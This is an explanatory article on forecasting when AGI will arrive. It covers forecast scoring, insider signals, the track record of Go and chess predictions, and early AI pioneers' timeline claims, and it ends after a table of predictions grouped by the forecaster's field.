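# Expert and insider signals about when AGI will arrive, and the track record of AI milestone predictions

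## What counts as a milestone, a forecast and an insider signal?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Nobody knows when it will arrive. Most estimates start from technical trends, such as growth in the computing power developers use to train models, but two other kinds of evidence are also important in the debate. One is the record of earlier predictions about AI in areas such as chess, Go and mathematics, including how far off they were and whether they were too early or too late. The other is what people inside the leading AI companies expect, say and disclose, on the assumption that they have seen things the public has not.

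Forecasting track records and insider statements are both easy to misuse. A forecaster who was right about a board game may know nothing useful about AGI, and an executive who expects AGI in two years may be well informed, trying to raise money, or both. Telling these cases apart requires some defined terms and a little arithmetic.

### Milestones and timelines

A milestone is a specific achievement whose date someone can predict and others can later check. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) argue that a forecasting target is not very useful unless it is well specified and its outcome is unambiguous. They give chess as a good example. In the 1995 first edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onward, extended the line, and concluded that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov,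 then world champion, in 1997. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov that year. A win in any other year would have shown that the forecast was too early or too late.

Most AI milestones are harder to judge than the result of a chess match. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about the dates they expected for 39 tasks. A task counted as "feasible" once a leading, well-funded lab would need no more than a year to get AI to do it, whether or not any lab decided to try. A laundry-folding robot could therefore count as feasible even if no lab had built one, so anyone scoring these forecasts has to judge what labs could have done as well as what they did.

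In this field, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AGI, or some other stated level of AI, arrives. No one can check its accuracy yet, because the event has not happened. There is also little to check it against in the meantime. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that no metric measures progress toward general machine intelligence the way chess ratings measured computers' progress toward Kasparov's level.

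Forecasts differ in how soon they can be checked. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey of AI experts and other forecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists in April and May 2026 forecast both the longest software task that AI would manage by the end of 2026 and the year in which AGI would exist. The software forecast can be checked within months, but some panelists may not live to see the AGI forecast checked.

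Accuracy on short-range questions may not be a good guide to whose long-range forecasts to trust, because two forecasters can agree about next year's test scores and disagree completely about what those scores will lead to. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues designed LEAP (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025) partly to learn whether short-run accuracy goes with particular beliefs about the long run. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that, on one set of questions about 2025, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as people who expected them later.

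### Reading a distribution of dates

Suppose a forecaster, Ana, gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, a 50% chance by the end of 2035 and a 90% chance by the end of 2060. This means she gives it a 40% chance of arriving from 2029 to 2035, a 40% chance from 2036 to 2060, and a 10% chance of arriving later or never. Her median is 2035, but she gives that particular year a chance of perhaps 6%, so a newspaper that reports "Ana predicts AGI in 2035" misrepresents her forecast.

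Ana gave a 50% chance to 2035 ending without AGI. Ben gave it 80%, since he had put only 20% on AGI by then. If 2035 does end without AGI, the outcome favors Ben over Ana by 80 to 50, or 1.6 to 1 (the likelihood ratio), which should move an open-minded observer only a little. Ana need not abandon her view either. She had put 40 of her remaining 50 percentage points on AGI arriving between then and the end of 2060, so she should now give it an 80% chance of arriving in that period. If 2060 also passes without AGI, the evidence against her forecast will be stronger, because she originally gave that outcome only a 10% chance.

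A run of misses is stronger evidence against a forecaster than a single miss. If Ana's medians are well calibrated, ten unrelated events will all come later than she forecast only once in 1,024 tries. The milestone record is therefore useful because it has many dates to check forecasts against, while AGI has only one. But AI milestones are seldom unrelated. A single advance in method can bring a dozen of them forward together, and the resulting dozen errors are then little more evidence than one.

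Real answers resemble Ana's. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the raw responses from Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of researchers. When respondents were asked how many years it would take for human-level machines to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely, the median answers were 5, 20 and 50 years. "Median" has two meanings here. A person's median is the date by which they give the event a 50% chance, and the group's median is the middle one of all the answers. Respondents differed widely, with answers for the 50% date running from 7 years at the 15th percentile to 50 years at the 85th.

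Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth distribution to each person's three points, then averaged the results to get one curve for the whole group. Adamczewski recommends quoting at least two points on this kind of curve, such as the 20% and 80% dates, rather than just the median year. LEAP's organizers often ask for quartiles. A 25th-percentile forecast of 2039 means a 25% chance that the event happens by 2039.

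### The Brier score

Once an event has happened, or its deadline has passed, a forecast can get a mark. The usual one is the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. In its modern form, which the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains, it is the average squared gap between the probability p that a forecaster gave and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

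Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here are three invented forecasts. Ana gives a 90% chance that an AI system will win a mathematics contest, and it wins. She gives a 70% chance that driverless taxis will start operating in her city by the end of the year, and they don't. She gives a 20% chance that a robot will finish the local marathon, and none does.

- Contest: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- Taxis: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49
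- Marathon: (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04

The sum is 0.54, and dividing by three gives a score of 0.18. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. Ana did better than someone who answers 50% to everything, who would score 0.25, though the taxi question took away most of her lead. If she had rounded her answers to 100%, 100% and 0%, she would have been right two times out of three but scored 0.33, worse than answering 50% every time.

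In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) designed that penalty to give weather forecasters no reason to report anything except what they believed. If a forecaster believes the chance is p and states q, her expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Her choice of q doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when q equals p, so she gets the lowest expected penalty by stating what she believes.

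Brier's original formula adds the squared error on "rain" to the squared error on "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly double the modern score for a yes-or-no question. Well-known results from forecasting tournaments use this older scale. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* calculates that a forecaster who says 80% and is right 80% of the time scores 0.32 on it. The same forecaster scores 0.16 on the modern scale. Everyone scores better on easy questions, so two scores are comparable only when they come from the same questions.

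### How the definition moves the date

A forecast of AGI depends on how the forecaster defines AGI. Grace and colleagues asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel a longer definition of AGI that included numbers.

| | HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | AGI (LEAP) |
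|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Every task | At least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Human standard | Human workers | The 90th-percentile professional, at 2025 performance |
| Cost | Less than human workers | Up to five times the cost of human labor |
| Availability | Feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it | Commercially available |
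| Assumption behind the date | Science continues without major disruption | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| 50% date | 2047 (asked in 2023) | 2050 (asked in 2026) |

The survey dates for HLMI are earlier than those for LEAP's AGI, even though HLMI seems much harder to achieve. HLMI includes plumbing and surgery, and it requires machines to cost less than human workers, whereas LEAP's AGI may cost five times as much. The earlier dates are also surprising because the HLMI answers are older, and AI improved a great deal between the two surveys.

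Several things besides the wording are at work. Different people answered. LEAP's AGI has to be on sale, and the question counts AGI as having arrived only when more than half the panelists agree that it exists, which builds in a delay while skeptics come round. The year 2050 is also conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 at all, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and the true even-odds date lies some years further out. (This is rough, since it multiplies the medians of two separate answers.)

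The 2023 survey gives a cleaner test of wording. Grace and colleagues asked some of the researchers about HLMI and others about the "full automation of labor", reached when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date for full automation was 2116, 69 years after the date for HLMI, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks and the two dates ought to be close. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they suggest that respondents may have been more cautious because they had just been thinking about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. Whatever the cause, a gap of ten or twenty years between two published forecasts does not prove that the forecasters disagree about AI.

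Forecasts that use the same label may not be about the same milestone. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom also used the name HLMI, but for machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is a far lower bar. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Some forecasters mean the first working system in a lab, while others mean its effects on the economy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045, who could both be right.

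### Who makes the forecasts

Published AI researchers, such as those in the 2023 survey, know the technology firsthand. Grace and colleagues concede that the respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. People who chose the field may also be more hopeful about it than most.

Superforecasters, by contrast, earned their title through accuracy, most of them by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. They are practiced at weighing evidence and turning it into numerical estimates, but their record is mainly on short-term geopolitical questions. They may also rely too heavily on the assumption that the world changes slowly.

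Independent AI forecasters study AI trends closely without working at a leading AI company. Examples include Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the start-up Mechanize and has argued that AGI is decades away. They usually know the public data better than anyone else, but they have also tied their reputations to a thesis, which makes it awkward for them to change their minds.

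Insiders are the leaders and staff of AI companies. Leaders see unreleased models and spending plans, while staff see the training runs and use the newest systems in their own work. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can and cannot do. Financial incentives may bias insiders' forecasts in either direction. A company seeking investors gains if AGI looks near. But the signers also saw strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, which is easier if a company's systems look harmless. Staff may own shares, and they often joined because they already thought AGI was close.

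The groups overlap, and people move between them, but surveys of "experts" tend to include few insiders. Employees of top AI labs made up 18% of the experts invited to join LEAP but only 8% of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues correct for this by giving the lab employees' answers more weight.

### Opinion, costly action and disclosed evidence

An insider signal is anything that reveals what insiders know or believe. The most common kind is a stated opinion, given in an interview, an essay or a survey answer. Opinions are useful because they come with dates, but people risk little by giving them. An executive who wrongly predicts AGI in 2027 faces few consequences, and may have raised a lot of money in the meantime.

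Actions can be harder to fake than statements. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, a policy brief from a Georgetown University research center, defines a signal as costly if the sender would suffer political, reputational or financial harm for failing to follow through. Some insiders accept the harm at the outset. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he declined to sign an agreement not to disparage the company, which put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. Taking that risk makes his sincerity hard to doubt.

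Even when an action shows that a belief is sincere, it can be unclear what the belief is. Kokotajlo's choice was evidence that he was seriously worried about AI and about OpenAI, but only indirect evidence of when he expected AGI. Spending is also ambiguous. Sarma and colleagues treat capital investment as an informed bet by people with something to lose, which is fair, but a data center can pay for itself by running chatbots, and a company may build one mainly because its rivals are building theirs. A company that delays a model gives up revenue, but its leaders may be worried about safety, security, or a product that doesn't work yet.

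Outsiders can use disclosed evidence without having to judge whether insiders are sincere. It includes test results, internal records and audits by people with access to a company's systems. In May 2026, for example, METR published a measurement of the time horizon of a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos model. A time horizon is the length of task, in human expert working time, that a model completes with a stated success rate. At 80% success, Mythos reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on software tasks. Readers can draw conclusions from that number without trusting anyone at Anthropic about the future. However, the evidence may be selective, since a company usually decides which models outsiders may test, and when. Inferring a date for AGI from a result on programming tasks also requires a further argument, about which insiders and outsiders may well disagree.

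## How far off were forecasts of the computer victory at Go?

The computer victory at Go is the best-known example of an AI milestone that came sooner than experts expected. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest players in the world. Commentators said at the time that experts had thought such a win was at least ten years away. Some had, but others predicted the date to within a year or two, and nobody seems to have run a proper survey.

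### Why Go was hard for computers

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the one who controls more of the board wins. The first player has 361 possible opening moves, compared with 20 in chess, so a program that tries every move and every reply soon has far too many positions to examine.

Those positions are also hard to judge. A chess program can roughly estimate who is ahead by adding up the pieces, but Go has no such shortcut. David Levy, a chess master who worked on game-playing programs for decades, explained in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play* that strong Go players say one side has "better shape" but cannot define or measure it for a programmer.

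Early Go programs relied largely on handmade patterns and played badly. Go players make up for a difference in skill by letting the weaker side start with extra stones on the board, usually nine at most. Müller (2015) recalls in a conference talk, *Computer Go Research*, that he gave one of the leading programs 29 stones in a 1998 game and still won.

Monte Carlo tree search changed this from about 2006. To evaluate a move, the program plays out the rest of the game many times, choosing moves quickly and partly at random, and records only who won. One such game tells you almost nothing about the move, but the average of a hundred is a decent guide. The program then runs more simulations of the moves that have done well so far. In one position that Müller showed, the program Fuego ran 18,000 simulated games and spent more than 14,000 of them on a single move. Nobody had to define good shape,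 and faster computers now helped, whereas extra processing power had made little difference to Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*.

Programs soon began to beat professionals in handicap games. In August 2008 MoGo beat Myungwan Kim, an 8-dan professional (the top rank is 9 dan), with a nine-stone handicap, or eight by Müller's account. In 2009 MoGo beat Chou Chun-hsun, a 9-dan, with seven stones, and Fuego beat Chou without a handicap on a small 9-by-9 board. In March 2012 Zen beat a leading professional with four stones.

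Then progress seemed to stall. Müller reported in 2015 that programs sometimes beat professionals when given a four-stone handicap but lost when given three stones. They also could not reliably beat strong amateurs without a handicap. According to the Wikipedia article *Computer Go*, Crazy Stone, one of the two best programs, won its first game against the German amateur Franz-Jozef Dickhut by 1.5 points but lost the match.

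### The dated predictions

The most famous forecast, and the worst, came from the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut. After Deep Blue's chess victory in 1997, he told *The New York Times*, "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go". In a 2016 article by the same reporter, reprinted in the Deccan Herald, Hut admitted that he had been "way off". Levy did little better. He had predicted the right year for the chess victory, but from about 1994 he repeatedly said that a computer victory at Go would take until about 2035.

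Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of the designers of Deep Blue, was more hopeful. According to Reliable Plant's summary, *Brute-force analysis needed to master complex game*, he expected chips to improve enough within a decade for a special-purpose machine to master Go by sheer calculation. Shriver (2007), in *Former Deep Blue Research working on Go*, told other Go programmers that Hsu was already organizing a student project to test the idea. Hsu's timing was about right, but AlphaGo won by a different method.

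Bob Hearn, a researcher at Dartmouth College, used MoGo's 2008 win over Kim to estimate how long a program would need to catch up with Kim. One of MoGo's programmers had said that with twice the computing power, the program beat the original version 63% of the time, which Hearn took to be worth half a stone. A full stone therefore required two doublings, or about four years of hardware progress. Kim thought that the game would have been hard for MoGo with eight stones, which gave an estimate of 8 × 4 = 32 years. Hearn found this surprisingly long, since ten years seemed "intuitively reasonable", but thought that better algorithms might save only a decade or so.

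Hiroshi Yamashita, a Go programmer, instead extended the trend in how well programs played, which reflected better software as well as faster machines. In 2011 this trend pointed to a computer victory in four years. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016), published the day before the Lee match, cites Yamashita's forecast as evidence that a simple extrapolation can beat an expert's gut feeling. But Hearn's estimate was also an extrapolation, and it was much worse than Hearn's own gut feeling. It left out improvements in software, which turned out to matter a great deal.

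Most of the ten-year forecasts that people quoted in 2016 date from 2014. That year Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, told *Wired* that a computer victory might take ten years, though he said he did not like to make predictions. Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that programs had been improving by about one dan a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade if this continued. That estimate depends on which ranking scale is used. Bostrom put the best program at 6 dan amateur in fast games. Professional ranks are much closer together than amateur ones, and computer-go.info treats a 9-dan professional as equal to a 9-dan amateur. On that scale, one dan a year would have closed the gap in three years.

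Others expected a quicker result. In December 2014 Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey published a neural network that had learned from professional games and beat an older program, GNU Go, 86% of the time without looking ahead. The Chessprogramming wiki lists an *MIT Technology Review* headline from that month that described such networks as "Set to Thrash the Best Human Go Players". A few weeks later Michael Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved a form of poker, told Brundage that superhuman Go would take five years at most.

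Go players were less optimistic. phillip1882 (2015), in *when do you think computers 9 dan?*, polled members of a Go forum from June to 3 October 2015. Of 21 voters, 8 chose 2025 and 10 chose 2030 or later. The other three chose 2020, the earliest option, so nobody could have chosen the correct date.

| Forecast | Made in | Predicted wait (years) | Actual wait until Lee's defeat (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
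| Levy | From about 1994 | Up to 41 | Up to 22 |
| Hut | 1997 | 100 or more | 19 |
| Hsu | 2007 | Up to 10 | 8 |
| Hearn's calculation | 2008 | 32 | 8 |
| Hearn's intuition | 2008 | 10 | 8 |
| Yamashita | 2011 | 4 | 5 |
| Coulom | 2014 | 10 | 2 |
| Bostrom | 2014 | 10 | 2 |
| Bowling | Early 2015 | At most 5 | 1 |
| Go forum (median vote) | Mid-2015 | 10 | Under 1 |

Most of these forecasts placed the victory too late, and only Yamashita's placed it too early. Ten years was a popular estimate, which was good in 2008 but too long by 2014 and 2015, when people were still giving it.

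### What DeepMind knew, and when

At least one insider had the date right. In *Go and AI*, Charles Matthews told a Go forum that DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, whom he knew through the game, expected AI to have solved Go by about 2016. Matthews explained that "solved" was his own word and meant the level Deep Blue had reached in chess. Other members were doubtful. One correctly guessed the method, a neural network combined with Monte Carlo search, but thought that reaching professional level this way needed "a bit of a leap of faith".

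AlphaGo used a policy network to suggest promising moves and a value network to estimate who was winning, a judgment that programmers had never managed to write down. In October 2015 it played Fan Hui, a professional and three-time European champion, and won all five formal games but lost two of five informal games played at a faster pace. Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* reports that the match was private, with only a few spectators.

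DeepMind kept the result quiet until 27 January 2016, when Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced it in *AlphaGo*, alongside a paper in *Nature*. For more than three months, outsiders were still guessing when a program would first beat a professional on even terms, while a few people at Google knew that one already had. Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association, had expected to wait another five to ten years for a program that could beat the top players, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

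In the six weeks between the announcement and the match with Lee, most professionals still backed Lee. Kim, who had lost to MoGo in 2008, reviewed the Fan Hui games and concluded that the program had no chance. Laskos, in *Go has fallen to computer domination?*, relays Kim's report that professionals who had studied the games generally thought AlphaGo would need one or two extra stones against Lee. Laskos estimated that a stone at this level was worth perhaps 300 points on the Elo scale, which converts rating gaps into winning chances. With a gap of one or two stones, the October program would have won between 3% and 15% of its games against Lee. Lee predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1.

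Brundage thought that AlphaGo had a very good chance of beating Lee. DeepMind's paper showed how the program's rating rose with the number of graphics processors (GPUs) it used, and Brundage extended that trend to the longer thinking time of the Lee match. The result was close to Lee's rating of about 3500, before counting any improvement in the software since October. Brundage also made good use of an insider signal, taking account of Hassabis's apparent confidence because Hassabis could see how the current version did against the October one.

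AlphaGo won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth. "I never thought I would lose," Lee said after the first game, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *In big win for AI, Google computer AlphaGo defeats legendary Go player*. Kim may well have been right about the version that beat Fan. The professionals erred by judging AlphaGo on its October games, because DeepMind had spent another five months improving it.

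### Did a survey of experts predict a longer wait?

Reports of AlphaGo's success often mentioned earlier expert predictions. Scientific American wrote that "many" had predicted at least ten more years, and the Wikipedia article *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* cites Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, as saying that experts had thought a win was ten years away. Neither cites a survey. Brundage, who had reviewed research on AI forecasting, knew of no rigorous attempt to collect expert opinion on computer Go and suspected that people were picking out the most pessimistic quotations.

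The closest thing to a poll of computer scientists is a show of hands in June 2012 at a celebration of Alan Turing's centenary, which many Turing Award winners attended. A moderator counted down from ninety years in steps of ten, and only one person spoke up for less than ten. The computer victory came less than four years later. However, the computer chess pioneer Ken Thompson had just warned the audience about overoptimistic predictions, and some people seem to have misunderstood the question. Hearn also polled a mailing list of Go programmers, though he said the poll was not very scientific.

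*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in May and June 2016, after Lee had already lost to AlphaGo. It asked 42 of them when AI would beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players had played. For comparison, they were told that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, and Lee perhaps 50,000 in his lifetime. As a group, they gave this a 50% chance of happening within 17.6 years, or by around the end of 2033. Their forecast was about how efficiently machines will learn, so it doesn't show when they had expected AlphaGo's victory.

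The popular claim is partly right, since several well-informed people, including the creator of one of the best Go programs, did expect a computer victory to take another decade. But there is no evidence that this was the typical view among AI researchers.

### Was AlphaGo a jump?

People who study AI timelines still argue about whether AlphaGo broke the trend in computer Go. If it did, other abilities might also arrive with little warning. Diamond called the win over Fan a "large, sudden jump in strength", and AlphaGo's record against other programs supports this. It won 494 of 495 games against opponents such as Crazy Stone and Zen. Under the Elo formula, that record implies a lead of over 1,000 points, though the estimate is imprecise because it rests on a single loss.

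*AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who argued that earlier systems already contained nearly all of AlphaGo's technical ingredients, yet AlphaGo "broke trends on Go performance". He concluded more generally that a system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights may have much less than 95% of the ability.

Brundage in effect replied by comparing the programs' hardware. Crazy Stone used no GPUs, and Brundage found no rival program that ran on more than about 36 ordinary processors. The smallest version of AlphaGo in DeepMind's tests had 48 processors and one GPU, and it was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. The largest had 1,920 processors and 280 GPUs. The added hardware raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2200 to well over 3000, roughly the gap between amateur and professional, with no change in the basic method. DeepMind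 also had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook had one or two working on a rival program.

AlphaGo's rivals were also improving quickly. Facebook's program gained two or three amateur ranks in a few months once it combined neural networks with tree search, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan on a Go server in January 2016. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of schedule, and possibly not ahead at all after adjusting fairly for hardware, data and effort.

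The handicap games provide a rough check. Programs needed nine stones to beat a professional in August 2008 and four in March 2012, and a straight line through those two results reaches zero in early 2015. But programs still needed four stones in late 2015, and a line from the 2008 result to that one reaches zero around 2021. AlphaGo beat Lee a year later than the first line implies and about five years earlier than the second. The opponents varied and each line rests on only two results, but the games give little support to the idea that the win came decades early.

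*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that programs took more than thirty years to get from beginner to superhuman level. It puts the end of that period in 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, and a new version beat that AlphaGo in 89 games out of 100. Using 2017 as the end point would lengthen Coulom's actual wait from two years to three, still far short of the ten years forecast.

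Brundage is probably right that AlphaGo's strength was less surprising given its hardware than given its date. But that would have been of limited help to a forecaster in 2014, who had to predict the date. Even someone who knew exactly how playing strength depended on computing power would have had to guess that Google would soon devote 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs to a board game (computer-go.info's figures for the Fan match). A few people did anticipate this. Brundage mentions that game AI experts at a gathering about a year before the match generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress.

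### How much one surprise is worth

Even Coulom's forecast was not a terrible miss. If his median was ten years, and the chance of a computer winning was the same each year until one did, then he gave a win within two years a 13% chance. Someone with a median of five years would have given it 24%. The result favors the second forecaster by less than two to one, which is weak evidence for preferring short forecasts in general. The misses by Bostrom and the Go forum add little to this evidence because they concern the same event.

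Go is also subject to selection bias, because people remember it as a surprise, while milestones that fail to arrive on time rarely make the news. It shows that well-informed people can forecast a milestone far too late, but finding out how often they do requires a list of milestones drawn up before the results were known.

Go was also unusually well suited to computers. The rules are fixed, every game has a clear winner, and a program can easily play itself millions of times, none of which is true of most jobs. In 1997 the *Times* reporter wrote that defeating a Go champion would be a sign that AI was becoming "as good as the real thing", but no longer thought so in 2016, after AlphaGo had defeated one. In the 2016 article, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that AlphaGo could not even play a similar game with different rules.

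Hassabis's forecast is similarly limited as evidence about insiders. It was accurate, probably in part because he had private knowledge. But he had an easier task than anyone forecasting AGI, because he was predicting the result of a project he ran, perhaps a year ahead, with Google's computers available to speed it up.

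## Did earlier generations expect human-level AI too soon?

Forecasters mostly expected computers to win at Go later than they did. In the 1950s and 1960s, several founders of AI made the opposite error about the field as a whole, expecting machines to match people within a few decades. Skeptics still bring up those forecasts when someone says that AGI is near. Most of the failures are real, but the most extreme of the famous quotations is probably not authentic, and a spreadsheet error invalidated one of the main findings of the best-known study of such predictions.

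### What the founders predicted

In November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a talk written with fellow AI pioneer Allen Newell. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints its four predictions. The first was that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it from competing. The others were that a computer would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. People often date the chess forecast to 1958, when the talk appeared in print. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, 40 years after the talk. No computer had proved an important new theorem by 1967 either.

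Simon also wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date this to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original sources for the funder Open Philanthropy, traces it to 1960. He doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, because Simon wrote in the same passage that people would keep a comparative advantage in some manual work, face-to-face services and certain kinds of problem solving. This is only a partial defense, because people can have a comparative advantage in a job even if machines are better at it, as long as the machines' lead is larger elsewhere. The context shows that Simon expected people to go on working, but his claim about what machines could do was still wrong in 1980.

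In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or roughly 13 to 30 years, provided that it came within a century at all. In 1962 he guessed 1978. His best-known forecast, from 1965, was more cautious. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine, one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, within the twentieth century. By 1970 he expected it in about 1994, give or take ten years. All these dates have passed, but the 1965 forecast left up to a 50% chance of no such machine by 2000, so that miss alone is weak evidence against him.

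Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". If a generation is 30 years, his prediction had failed by 1997.

A more extreme forecast attributed to Minsky should not count as his. In a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied this at the time and later said Darrach had made it up. He had an obvious reason to disown the quotation, but Muehlhauser found good grounds to believe him. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said many of its direct quotes were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that the robot Shakey could travel about the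 moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

Many early optimists thought that great chess playing required the core of human intelligence, so a program that mastered chess would be most of the way to mastering everything else. This theory made their dates for human-level AI seem reasonable, but Deep Blue showed that it was false. A forecaster who relied on it would have gotten the date of AGI wrong even if they had predicted the chess victory exactly.

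After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems such as configuring computer orders. Only three of the forecasts that Muehlhauser examined date from between 1971 and 1992. The roboticist Hans Moravec made two of them, and all three extend the growth of computing power until it matches an estimate of the brain's. In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec expected supercomputers to reach that level by about 2010 and personal computers by about 2030. Supercomputers reached it earlier than he expected, but human-level AI did not arrive at the same time.

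### A bet on chess

The skeptics also made some correct predictions. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) describes a party in Edinburgh in August 1968 where David Levy, then the Scottish chess champion, beat the AI researcher John McCarthy in a friendly game. McCarthy replied that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy bet £500 that he was wrong, and McCarthy and their host, Donald Michie, each took half of the bet.

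Levy won the bet in 1978 by beating Chess 4.7, the strongest program of the day, 4½–1½ over six games. But he lost one game and admitted that the program was much stronger than he had thought possible when he made the bet. Deep Thought, a later program, beat him in a match in 1989, 21 years after the bet.

Levy's longer forecasts were worse. In 1973 he was tempted to speculate that no program would earn the title of International Master, which he held himself, before 2000, and he thought an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. He later changed his mind and correctly predicted the year of the chess victory, but others stayed doubtful for a long time. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel of experts in 1984 could not agree on whether a computer would ever beat the best human player. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and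 Munakata, 1997), the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan admits he had expected Kasparov to win "quite easily".

Experts' forecasts about chess erred in both directions. Simon, Newell and McCarthy predicted success much too early, and after their forecasts failed, some skeptics predicted it too late.

### The database of 95 predictions

Because a few famous names are a poor basis for judging experts in general, *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a larger sample. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had searched the literature since 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the prediction was a range and the 50% date if it gave one. Some cases required a guess, since "within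 thirty years" can mean either a range or a deadline.

The predictions differed widely, often by fifty years, but many clustered around twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). Predicting AI in twenty years is convenient because it sounds relevant but is unlikely to embarrass the predictor soon. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

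Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding was that experts' predictions looked like everyone else's, which suggested that expertise didn't improve predictions. But Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the dataset had no column for expertise. The column they had apparently used recorded how each person had arrived at a date. It marked 62 entries "expert authority", which seems to have meant that the prediction rested on an expert's judgment without further reasons. An AI researcher who did give reasons therefore counted as a non-expert. Five people, including Good and Moravec, appeared in both groups, and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was counted as an expert.

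The groups did differ when Armstrong sorted the predictions by the person's field instead. The table combines his figures with medians from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a version with 65 predictions that leaves out duplicates and survey results. "AGI researchers" are people working specifically on general AI.

| Group | 10–25 years away | Over 75 years away | Median date (predictions since 2000) |
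|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

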